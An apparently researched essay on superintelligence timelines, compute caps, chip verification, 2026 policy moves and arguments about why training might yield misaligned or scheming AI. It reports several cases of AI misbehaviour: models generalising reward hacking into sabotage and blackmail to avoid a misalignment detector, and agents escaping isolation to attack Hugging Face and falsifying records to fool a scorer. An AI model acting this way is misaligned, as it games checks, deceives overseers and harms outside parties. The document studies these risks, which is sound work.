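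Larger groups of forecasters mostly expect a longer wait. Metaculus combines the predictions of nearly two thousand volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023.

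| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It builds an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jack Clark | An AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | Within 1 to 10 years |
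| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Only the AI Futures Project's forecast is about superintelligence. The first two rows are about automating AI research, which an AI might do while still far from superintelligent. The time from there to superintelligence would depend on the returns to research, the supply of chips and how long each generation of AI takes. OpenAI's date is a goal, so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of what will happen.

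In the AI Impacts survey, the date by which machines could do every occupation is 69 years later than the date by which they could do every task better than people, though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job too. The survey put the two questions to different researchers, chosen at random, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. The Metaculus question with the later date requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay that date without making AI any worse at research.

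Forecasts also depend on their assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050, but only assuming the event happens before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their median would be later without that assumption. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing and in 2040 if they act decisively.

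Some of the disagreement about timing is real. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Elon Musk said on 22 November that superintelligence had already arrived, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

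The later forecasts are probably too late. The AI Impacts survey is three years old, and its date for tasks was already 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Superintelligence within ten years is a serious possibility, but none of these forecasts justifies confidence in a particular year.

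### The case that nobody can stop it

Some people in the industry go further and say that superintelligence will come soon whatever governments do. Their main reason is that a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the technology arrives anyway. The delay might also be short, since Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only four months. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

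Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower progress but thinks a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

This argument assumes that the winner could control what it built. A government would have no reason to race if it believed that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Common Dreams quotes Leo McKee-Reid, the head of an AI safety startup, as saying that China worries about existential risk too and that it is too early to give up on international policy. But the two governments would have to agree about the danger, and each would have to believe that the other did.

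Secrecy makes it harder to trust that others are complying with a delay. Companies use their best models internally before they release them, so AI research could become largely automated before outsiders noticed. A government could hide a project in a military data centre. Even if everyone obeyed a limit on computing power, better methods would gradually allow more capable systems to be built within it.

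### How long a limit on computing power would last

If governments capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, better algorithms would still allow developers to train more capable models under the cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of the permitted size will, after three years, match one that would use 27 times as much computing power today. To stop models from improving, regulators would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller projects, because a run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,700 after three years and about 400 after five.

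The limit would stay effective for longer if progress depends on scale, because small runs would then miss many of the gains. At the 1.5-fold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues give for small models, a capped run after three years would match a run with only about 3.4 times as much compute today. Efficiency might also stop tripling if the rules restricted chips for experiments as well as for training.

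Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in computing power would do. They use the standard growth model with one change: chips for experiments, not researchers, determine how fast methods improve. If companies always divide their chips between training and experiments in the same proportions, then:

growth rate of time horizons = c × growth rate of computing power

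The constant c comes from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If computing power grows half as fast, time horizons eventually grow half as fast too. To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in computing power but hardly at all in method. Time horizons rose with computing power about as predicted, though they levelled off slightly among the largest models.

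When they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028, the forecast date for AI that succeeds at half of all month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay grows to seven years, because AI is further from that milestone and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Limited spending causes the slowdown in this forecast, but a legal limit that slowed growth in computing power by the same amount should have a similar effect.

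Halving the growth of computing power would probably cause a shorter delay now. Whitfill and colleagues started from a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months, but Anthropic's more recent figure is about four months. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones (about 167 working hours) takes 3.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about two years, and the policy would add two more. At four months per doubling, it takes just over one year, and the policy would add only about one more.

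The model also excludes a software intelligence explosion, the case that worries people most. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the best systems have probably reached that level. If AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, a limit on chips would delay superintelligence less than Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Such limits therefore work best if a software explosion was unlikely anyway, but they would still have some effect if it was likely, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on.

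### Controlling the chips

Advanced AI needs chips that depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. If the governments that host these companies acted together, they could control most of the world's supply of these chips. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city.

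American export controls show how such control can fail. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped to provide restricted chips to China. Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. The United States loosened its own rules too, and by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November it moved to close the rental loophole and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Most of these failures came from weak enforcement and changing policy, which a determined government could fix.

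An international limit would need inspections too, because each country would want proof that the others were obeying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check that known data centres are doing what their owners claim, and that nobody is hiding others. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this:

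- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Suppose a country declares that a data centre spent three months training a certain model. Inspectors could repeat small parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust, to check that they get the same result. They could then compare the computation the declared work needed with the total estimated from the data centre's electricity meters. A large gap would point to a hidden training run.

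Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues think that states could probably evade the hardware checks until engineers solve a long list of problems. Their methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If efficiency triples every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years, near the bottom of that range.

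The United States and China could probably delay superintelligence by years if they agreed to limit chips and inspected each other. A single company or country acting alone might delay it by only months, unless it controlled an essential part of the chip supply. Any limit on chips would eventually stop working if research on better methods continued.

### What governments could agree to

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop work towards superintelligence now. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, to keep better methods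 from undermining the limit on training runs. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, since a new algorithm can start as a few lines of notes. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will and that further advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a slower advance. In its scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, and developers spend the extra decade solving alignment and spreading AI's benefits and power more widely. Even with this delay, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Because countries keep their chips, either side could break the deal and race ahead. But keeping the chips also limits what a small secret project could gain, since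 other countries would still have far more computing power. If they had destroyed their chips, such a project might gain a large advantage.

Chan and colleagues ask for less at first. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and governments to prepare ways of slowing it down. These could include limits on how fast AI's abilities may increase and powers to pause particular research projects in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite. They also want governments to fund research on verification and negotiate agreements against destabilising uses of AI.

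This approach gives up little if no explosion comes, but it depends on seeing one in time. METR needed eleven weeks to investigate Anthropic's research, and AI might improve a great deal in that time during a fast explosion. The MIRI proposal avoids that risk by stopping first, but it gives up much more if the danger turns out to be small or distant.

OpenAI suggests limiting AI's ability instead of its computing power. Companies could pass each threshold only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The main measure, used alongside other tests, would be perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A limit on ability would not weaken as methods improved. But a company can measure a model's ability only after at least partly training it, and outsiders would need access to the company's secret models to check the result.

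### What happened in 2026

AI companies slowed down in 2026, though mostly for weeks at a time. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Meta delayed its Muse model for months.

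These pauses are evidence that restraint is possible despite competition. But most followed specific incidents or failed tests, and rivals kept working, so the pauses are little help in predicting whether a company would stop for years because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

Governments have mostly asked for voluntary action. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general, so the accord covers less than its title suggests.

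A few days earlier, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China's government and a channel for the two countries to share information about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). These steps could help establish the trust and contacts that a treaty would need, though neither limits what anyone may build.

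Amodei went further on 30 November and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January.

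A waiting period puts a minimum on generation time. It would make singular growth impossible if everyone observed it, but a 14-day wait would hardly slow AI progress today. If a new generation takes three months, the wait makes it at most 15% longer, and less in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model. The same wait would matter more if generations became very short. A 90-day wait could nearly double a three-month generation.

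Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations after runaway self-improvement begins, he calculates, the waits would add only 84 days in total. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei wants the company to lead the industry so that others copy its safety practices, but thezvi points out that its lead also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

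### Calls for a ban

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a widely read warning about superintelligence on 22 November. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have used the company's AI to prove the famous Riemann Hypothesis. The proof had not been verified, but Wang took the claim as a sign that AI was now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field. He doubted that humans could control AI that improved itself without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also criticised the industry's "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

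In a second post the next day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang praised Meta's safety work and said Mark Zuckerberg had called on all companies to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of self-improving AI. Wang did not promise that Meta would stop. The statistician Will Fithian complained about this omission, Common Dreams reports, and called for a deal with China and an immediate halt to training new frontier models. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari and Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Wang by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

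Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until safety rules were in place, and create a federal Department of AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December (Mint, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*, 2026). He plans to revive the bill in January.

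The bill would need a workable definition of superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities became unacceptable. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue that their systems fell just short of the definition, and a ban that took effect only once a system met it might come too late. The proposed pause on advanced AI would avoid some of this difficulty because it would apply earlier.

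The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026), so a ban would need either his support or many Republican votes. A more modest bill, the FRONTIER Act, may have a better chance. According to Lau and colleagues, its Democratic sponsor is adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

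## Why training might produce an AI with the wrong goals

If policy delays superintelligence, the extra time would be useful mainly for getting its goals right before anyone builds it. Engineers can control those goals only indirectly, because current training methods respond to what an AI does, regardless of what it is trying to achieve.

A modern AI is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training goes roughly like this:

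1. Engineers start with random weights, so the network produces nonsense.
2. They show it part of a text, and it gives a probability to each word that might come next.
3. A program works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would have made the correct word more probable, and moves it slightly in that direction. This method is called gradient descent.
4. The program repeats this an enormous number of times, until the network predicts text well.
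5. Engineers then set the network tasks, and people or programs score its attempts. Further adjustments make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Nobody writes a goal into the network. Training scores a network only on its outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs throughout training get the same score, even if they would act very differently in other situations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red (*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, on their book's companion website). It might come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, and any of these motives could lead it to paint the barn.

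### A wrong score and a wrong lesson

Developers can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants a truthful medical assistant and pays people to rate its answers out of 10. If the raters believe in a popular remedy that doesn't work, they might give 9 to an answer that recommends it and 5 to an answer that says it is useless. Training then makes the false answer more likely, because the network learns correctly from scores that are wrong.

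An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of to collect the coin, according to a comment under Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Both goals earn full marks when the coin is on the right, and they lead to different behavior only when it is somewhere else.

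Better raters would help the medical assistant, but the game-playing AI needed more varied training levels. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the levels was enough to correct it. However, developers can use this fix only for situations they think of and can stage convincingly, and an opportunity to take over the world would be hard to stage.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, if a programmer reverses the way a strong chess program scores positions, the program will search just as hard for ways to lose.

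If the thesis is right, an AI could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. But the thesis doesn't establish which goals are likely. Companies train AI on human writing and reward it for helping people, so its goals won't be a random choice from everything possible. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human data makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but they doubt that the AI would pursue those concepts in just the way people mean them. To support that doubt, they need an argument about how training works, and they rely heavily on a comparison with evolution.

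### The analogy with evolution

Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but most of their descendants don't value passing on genes for its own sake. People invented contraception, and few were interested when sperm and egg banks gave them a chance to have hundreds of genetic children. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an informal online poll, which they advise readers not to take too seriously. About half of the more than 1,500 respondents said they would not pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes placed in a million children, the genetic equivalent of having tens of thousands of children.

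*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains how such a gap could arise. A squirrel hoards nuts by instinct, probably without knowing that they will feed it in winter. A squirrel that wanted to spread its genes, and planned for winter to that end, might do better. But planning takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive many winters before one could evolve, so the instinct evolved instead. The human taste for sugar also began as a crude guide, leading our ancestors to food that gave them energy, but now it leads people to make sucralose, which, according to AI Frontiers, contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to pick whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. An AI could therefore acquire crude drives that work well in training but lead to quite different results once it is clever enough to create new options for itself.

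*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for offering no theory that anyone could test against data. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, because no sensible developer would train an AI the way evolution produced people. Evolution selected genes, the genes built a brain, and the brain then did its own learning. At two updates a second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution took a single step. To copy this, a developer would have to let an AI learn for billions of steps towards objectives that didn't mention human values, with nobody correcting it. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker that fits landmines in place of hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn almost nothing from the fact that its cars sometimes explode. He is mainly disputing that AI's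 abilities will jump suddenly, but the difference between evolution and AI training matters for goals too, since gradient descent directly adjusts the network whose behaviour the developers are judging.

Evolution also had to shape behaviour before animals had the relevant concepts. Squirrels needed an instinct to store food before they could understand winter, and evolution could not make our ancestors desire genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns from a vast amount of text before developers start rewarding it for good conduct, so by then it has some concept of honesty. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates in a toy calculation that such a concept takes up at most a millionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion weights. Training may only have to connect an existing concept to the model's behaviour, which would be much easier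 than what evolution had to do.

A defender can reply that understanding an aim doesn't make anyone adopt it, since biologists understand genetic fitness and still use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to chatbots that flatter their users, even those at risk of psychosis, behavior that looks more like an instinct than a wish to help. But developers had often rewarded the flattery, so the example mostly shows what happens when training rewards the wrong behavior. It is weaker evidence that rewarding the right behavior would produce a strange goal.

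The analogy shows that selection for results can produce a mind that cares about something else and may keep caring about it even after learning what it was selected for. But a single case, from a process so unlike AI training, can't show how often this happens, so it gives little support to the book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

### Why training might reward deception

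Ajeya Cotra makes a more direct argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains an AI called Alex by having people rate its work on many kinds of difficult task. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful AI it can, that this training method is enough to make Alex extremely capable, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She wants to know what would happen if companies were this careless, and doesn't claim that they will be.

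By the end of training, Alex knows that it is an AI in training and understands its raters' psychology. The raters make mistakes, and Alex can predict some of them. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks there are 20 where the raters are wrong and Alex knows it. The raters give 10 points to any answer they think correct, but only 4 to an honest answer that contradicts them. Compare two strategies:

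- always be honest: 980 × 10 + 20 × 4 = 9,880 points
- be honest except when deception pays: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 points

Better raters would reduce the advantage of deception, but honesty could earn as much reward only if raters made no mistakes for Alex to exploit. If Magma sets traps and punishes the lies it catches, Alex can do better by learning to recognize the traps. Cotra expects measures like these to make Alex behave well in everyday use. She says small deceptions would not be a catastrophe in themselves, since employees and politicians deceive people in similar ways all the time. But she worries that Alex would have learned some strategy other than plain honesty, one that could have terrible results once Alex had real power.

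The argument compares the best scores the two strategies could achieve, but training may not find the best strategy. Trial and error can reinforce only lies the network actually tells. In the example, honesty earns full marks on 98% of tasks, so training might produce a mostly honest AI with bad habits on the few topics its raters get wrong. An AI could also learn to flatter people without ever thinking about its score, just as a waiter can become charming without calculating his tips.

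Carlsmith agrees with Cotra that careless feedback will probably teach AIs to seem better than they are. But he distinguishes an AI that wants a high score on its current task from a "schemer", which behaves well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. An AI that cares only about its current score has less reason to make long-term plans, although he notes that it might still try to seize control to get that score, especially if the task is long.

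Cotra's argument still shows that imperfect raters will reward some deception, and that obvious precautions would reduce the incentive to deceive without removing it. It doesn't show that an AI would develop long-term aims of its own.

### Counting goals

The counting argument is meant to show that an AI would probably have the wrong goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives its general form: if a process draws from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have some other goal.

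Counting arguments hold that training will probably give an AI the wrong goal because most possible goals are wrong. A good one also has to explain why training would fail to pick out the right goal. Hardly any arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build cars every day because they don't arrange the parts at random.

Carlsmith examines a version of this argument that counts only the goals that would earn a high score in training. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. A schemer would collect coins so that the developers don't change its goal, then pursue that goal once it has more power. Its long-term goal could be almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. An AI that scores well without scheming has to care about gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the score itself. If scheming is a good strategy, schemers can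 have far more of the high-scoring goals than other AIs can, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion as it stands. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant. Training might similarly favour AIs that don't scheme, even if far more goals lead to scheming. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome these odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This requires training to favour AIs that don't scheme, which it might do because a schemer spends effort on plotting that could have gone into the task.

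He does accept a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone gives a good reason why training would avoid it. He puts the chance at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train an AI that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its situation. This figure is his personal judgement, not the result of a count.

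Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They point out that similar reasoning would have predicted that neural networks could never learn a general rule. Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right is:

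19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

A network can fit a set of addition examples in many ways, and almost all of them get nearly every other addition problem wrong. Yet networks trained on such examples do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced bad networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These were usually close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training therefore avoids a huge number of bad networks, and we couldn't have predicted this by counting them.

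One commenter on their essay replies that they should count settings of the network's weights instead, because those are what training adjusts. Many more settings produce a simple rule than produce a particular jumble of answers. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, but it doesn't predict that AIs will learn the intended goal, because the simplest goal may not be the one people had in mind.

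Another reply is that a schemer, unlike a network that fails on new problems, would deliberately answer them correctly, so success on new problems can't show that an AI is honest. The coin experiment has the same limitation. It is encouraging that the AI learned to seek the coin when astronomically many odd rules would also have fitted the varied levels, but that AI was far too simple to scheme.

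Belrose and Pope also give reasons to think training disfavours schemers. For example, networks tend to learn behaviour that changes little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to switch suddenly from obedience to rebellion when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. This argument is more useful than counting because it addresses what training favours. But their evidence comes from AIs much weaker than the ones people fear.

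The counting argument shows little more than that good behaviour in training leaves an AI's goals uncertain. But its failure to show more doesn't make scheming unlikely. We would need strong evidence about whether training produces schemers to justify either a probability as low as 0.1% or a confident prediction of scheming.

### Whether a capable AI must want anything

These arguments matter most if a superintelligence has lasting goals, and some critics doubt that it must. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with general skills will also have wants. A robotaxi that can map any city, plan a route and find a way round a closed road, rather than follow one memorised route, behaves as if it wants to arrive. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objects that the car avoids the closed road because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design makes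 it defend its queen. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares never show why solving problems in general should require persistent goals that an AI would protect from change.

Part of this dispute is about the word "want", since Yudkowsky and Soares already say that Stockfish "wants" to win. If an AI reliably overcomes obstacles to some outcome, its lack of real desires doesn't protect the people in its way. But Stockfish does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off, because it evaluates only chess moves. An AI might likewise be brilliant at every task it is given without having any goal that outlasts the task.

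Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI would pursue an objective creatively, even if it had an explicit objective inside it. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. They expect that a planner with enough plans to choose from would pick one that exploits an error in its risk estimates, perhaps by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than one that involves blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

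Hospitals wouldn't buy a planner like that, and companies have a strong reason to build something better. Cotra assumes Magma deliberately trains Alex to make creative long-term plans, because such an AI is worth more. Developers could instead divide the planning among many specialised AIs, as Eric Drexler has suggested, so that none could plan well outside its own area. But Cotra expects the kind of training she describes to produce single AIs that can plan about as broadly as people do.

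The Changing Lanes reviewer has since moved a little towards the book's view. Anthropic reported a test in which models graded transcripts favourably about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the writer punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The reviewer thinks this behaviour falls short of a goal but is a step towards one.

Even an AI that can plan for years might do so only on other people's projects, and stop when they tell it to. So the objection is right that a superintelligence need not have lasting goals of its own. But it is much less reassuring about what companies will build, because the persistence that makes an AI useful on a long project would also make a wrong goal dangerous.

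## What present AI systems show, and whether it carries over

AI systems already misbehave in ways that bear on these arguments, and researchers have learned to reduce some of this misbehaviour. Because no existing system is a superintelligence, the causes of the misbehaviour matter more than the damage it does. Sometimes an AI does harm by mistake, for instance because it wrongly infers that it has permission, or breaks rules as a shortcut to finishing its current task. The case for extinction relies mostly on a worse cause, a lasting goal that an AI would keep from one task to the next and protect from change.

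### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high training or test score by a route the designers did not intend. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

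Jose and Stastny got a similar result with the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. Some versions of the model learned to cheat, and by the end of training they did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the versions in unrelated situations. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that its firm would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke the rules, which gave it a reason to invent a violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. Only the versions that had learned to cheat in training behaved worse in these tests.

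In some runs, Jose and Stastny prevented most of the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still cheated, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. Cheating alone therefore doesn't explain the misconduct. Jose and Stastny think the model already associates reward hacking with being misaligned, so training it to reward hack encourages other misaligned behaviour unless the instruction breaks that association.

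The remedy is unreliable. Another team that repeated the Anthropic experiment found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the idea in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. This seemed to work at first, since the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 over four runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36 over five runs). So a model can give the answers its developers want and still change in ways they didn't expect during later training.

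The experiments are better evidence that bad behavior learned in one situation spreads to others than that models have lasting goals. That counts against the hope that an AI rewarded for a few lies would learn to lie only on those topics. The original cheating was a shortcut. The blackmail looks more like the result of a lasting goal, because an AI that wanted to protect its aims would try to avoid monitoring. But each test was a separate staged scene, and the results don't show a model carrying a plan from one scene to the next.

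### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

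The trouble began when OpenAI unknowingly gave many agents tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could work out the correct answer to any task in the test. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they began looking for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that gave a reason for joining the attack said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Few needed to steal answers, since the group already had them.

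This was a shortcut, but the agents pursued it together for days. They divided up the work and passed it on to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to take that risk. The agents had in effect adopted a shared project larger than any one task, even if its purpose was only to beat the test.

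Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But the agents did try to falsify records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. The agents meant them to mislead the scorer, but they could also mislead a person who read the records later.

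The investigators could not rule out other motives. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit excluded events after 13 July and similar communication that had been going on in training since May. Even so, the incident lends some support to Carlsmith's suggestion that an AI might try to seize control just to get a high score. The agents under investigation broke into another company's systems for the sake of a test, though they came nowhere near seizing control.

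OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Reuters linked it to internal safety tests, but a failed test alone doesn't show whether a model made an error, took a shortcut or had aims of its own.

### Anthropic's incidents

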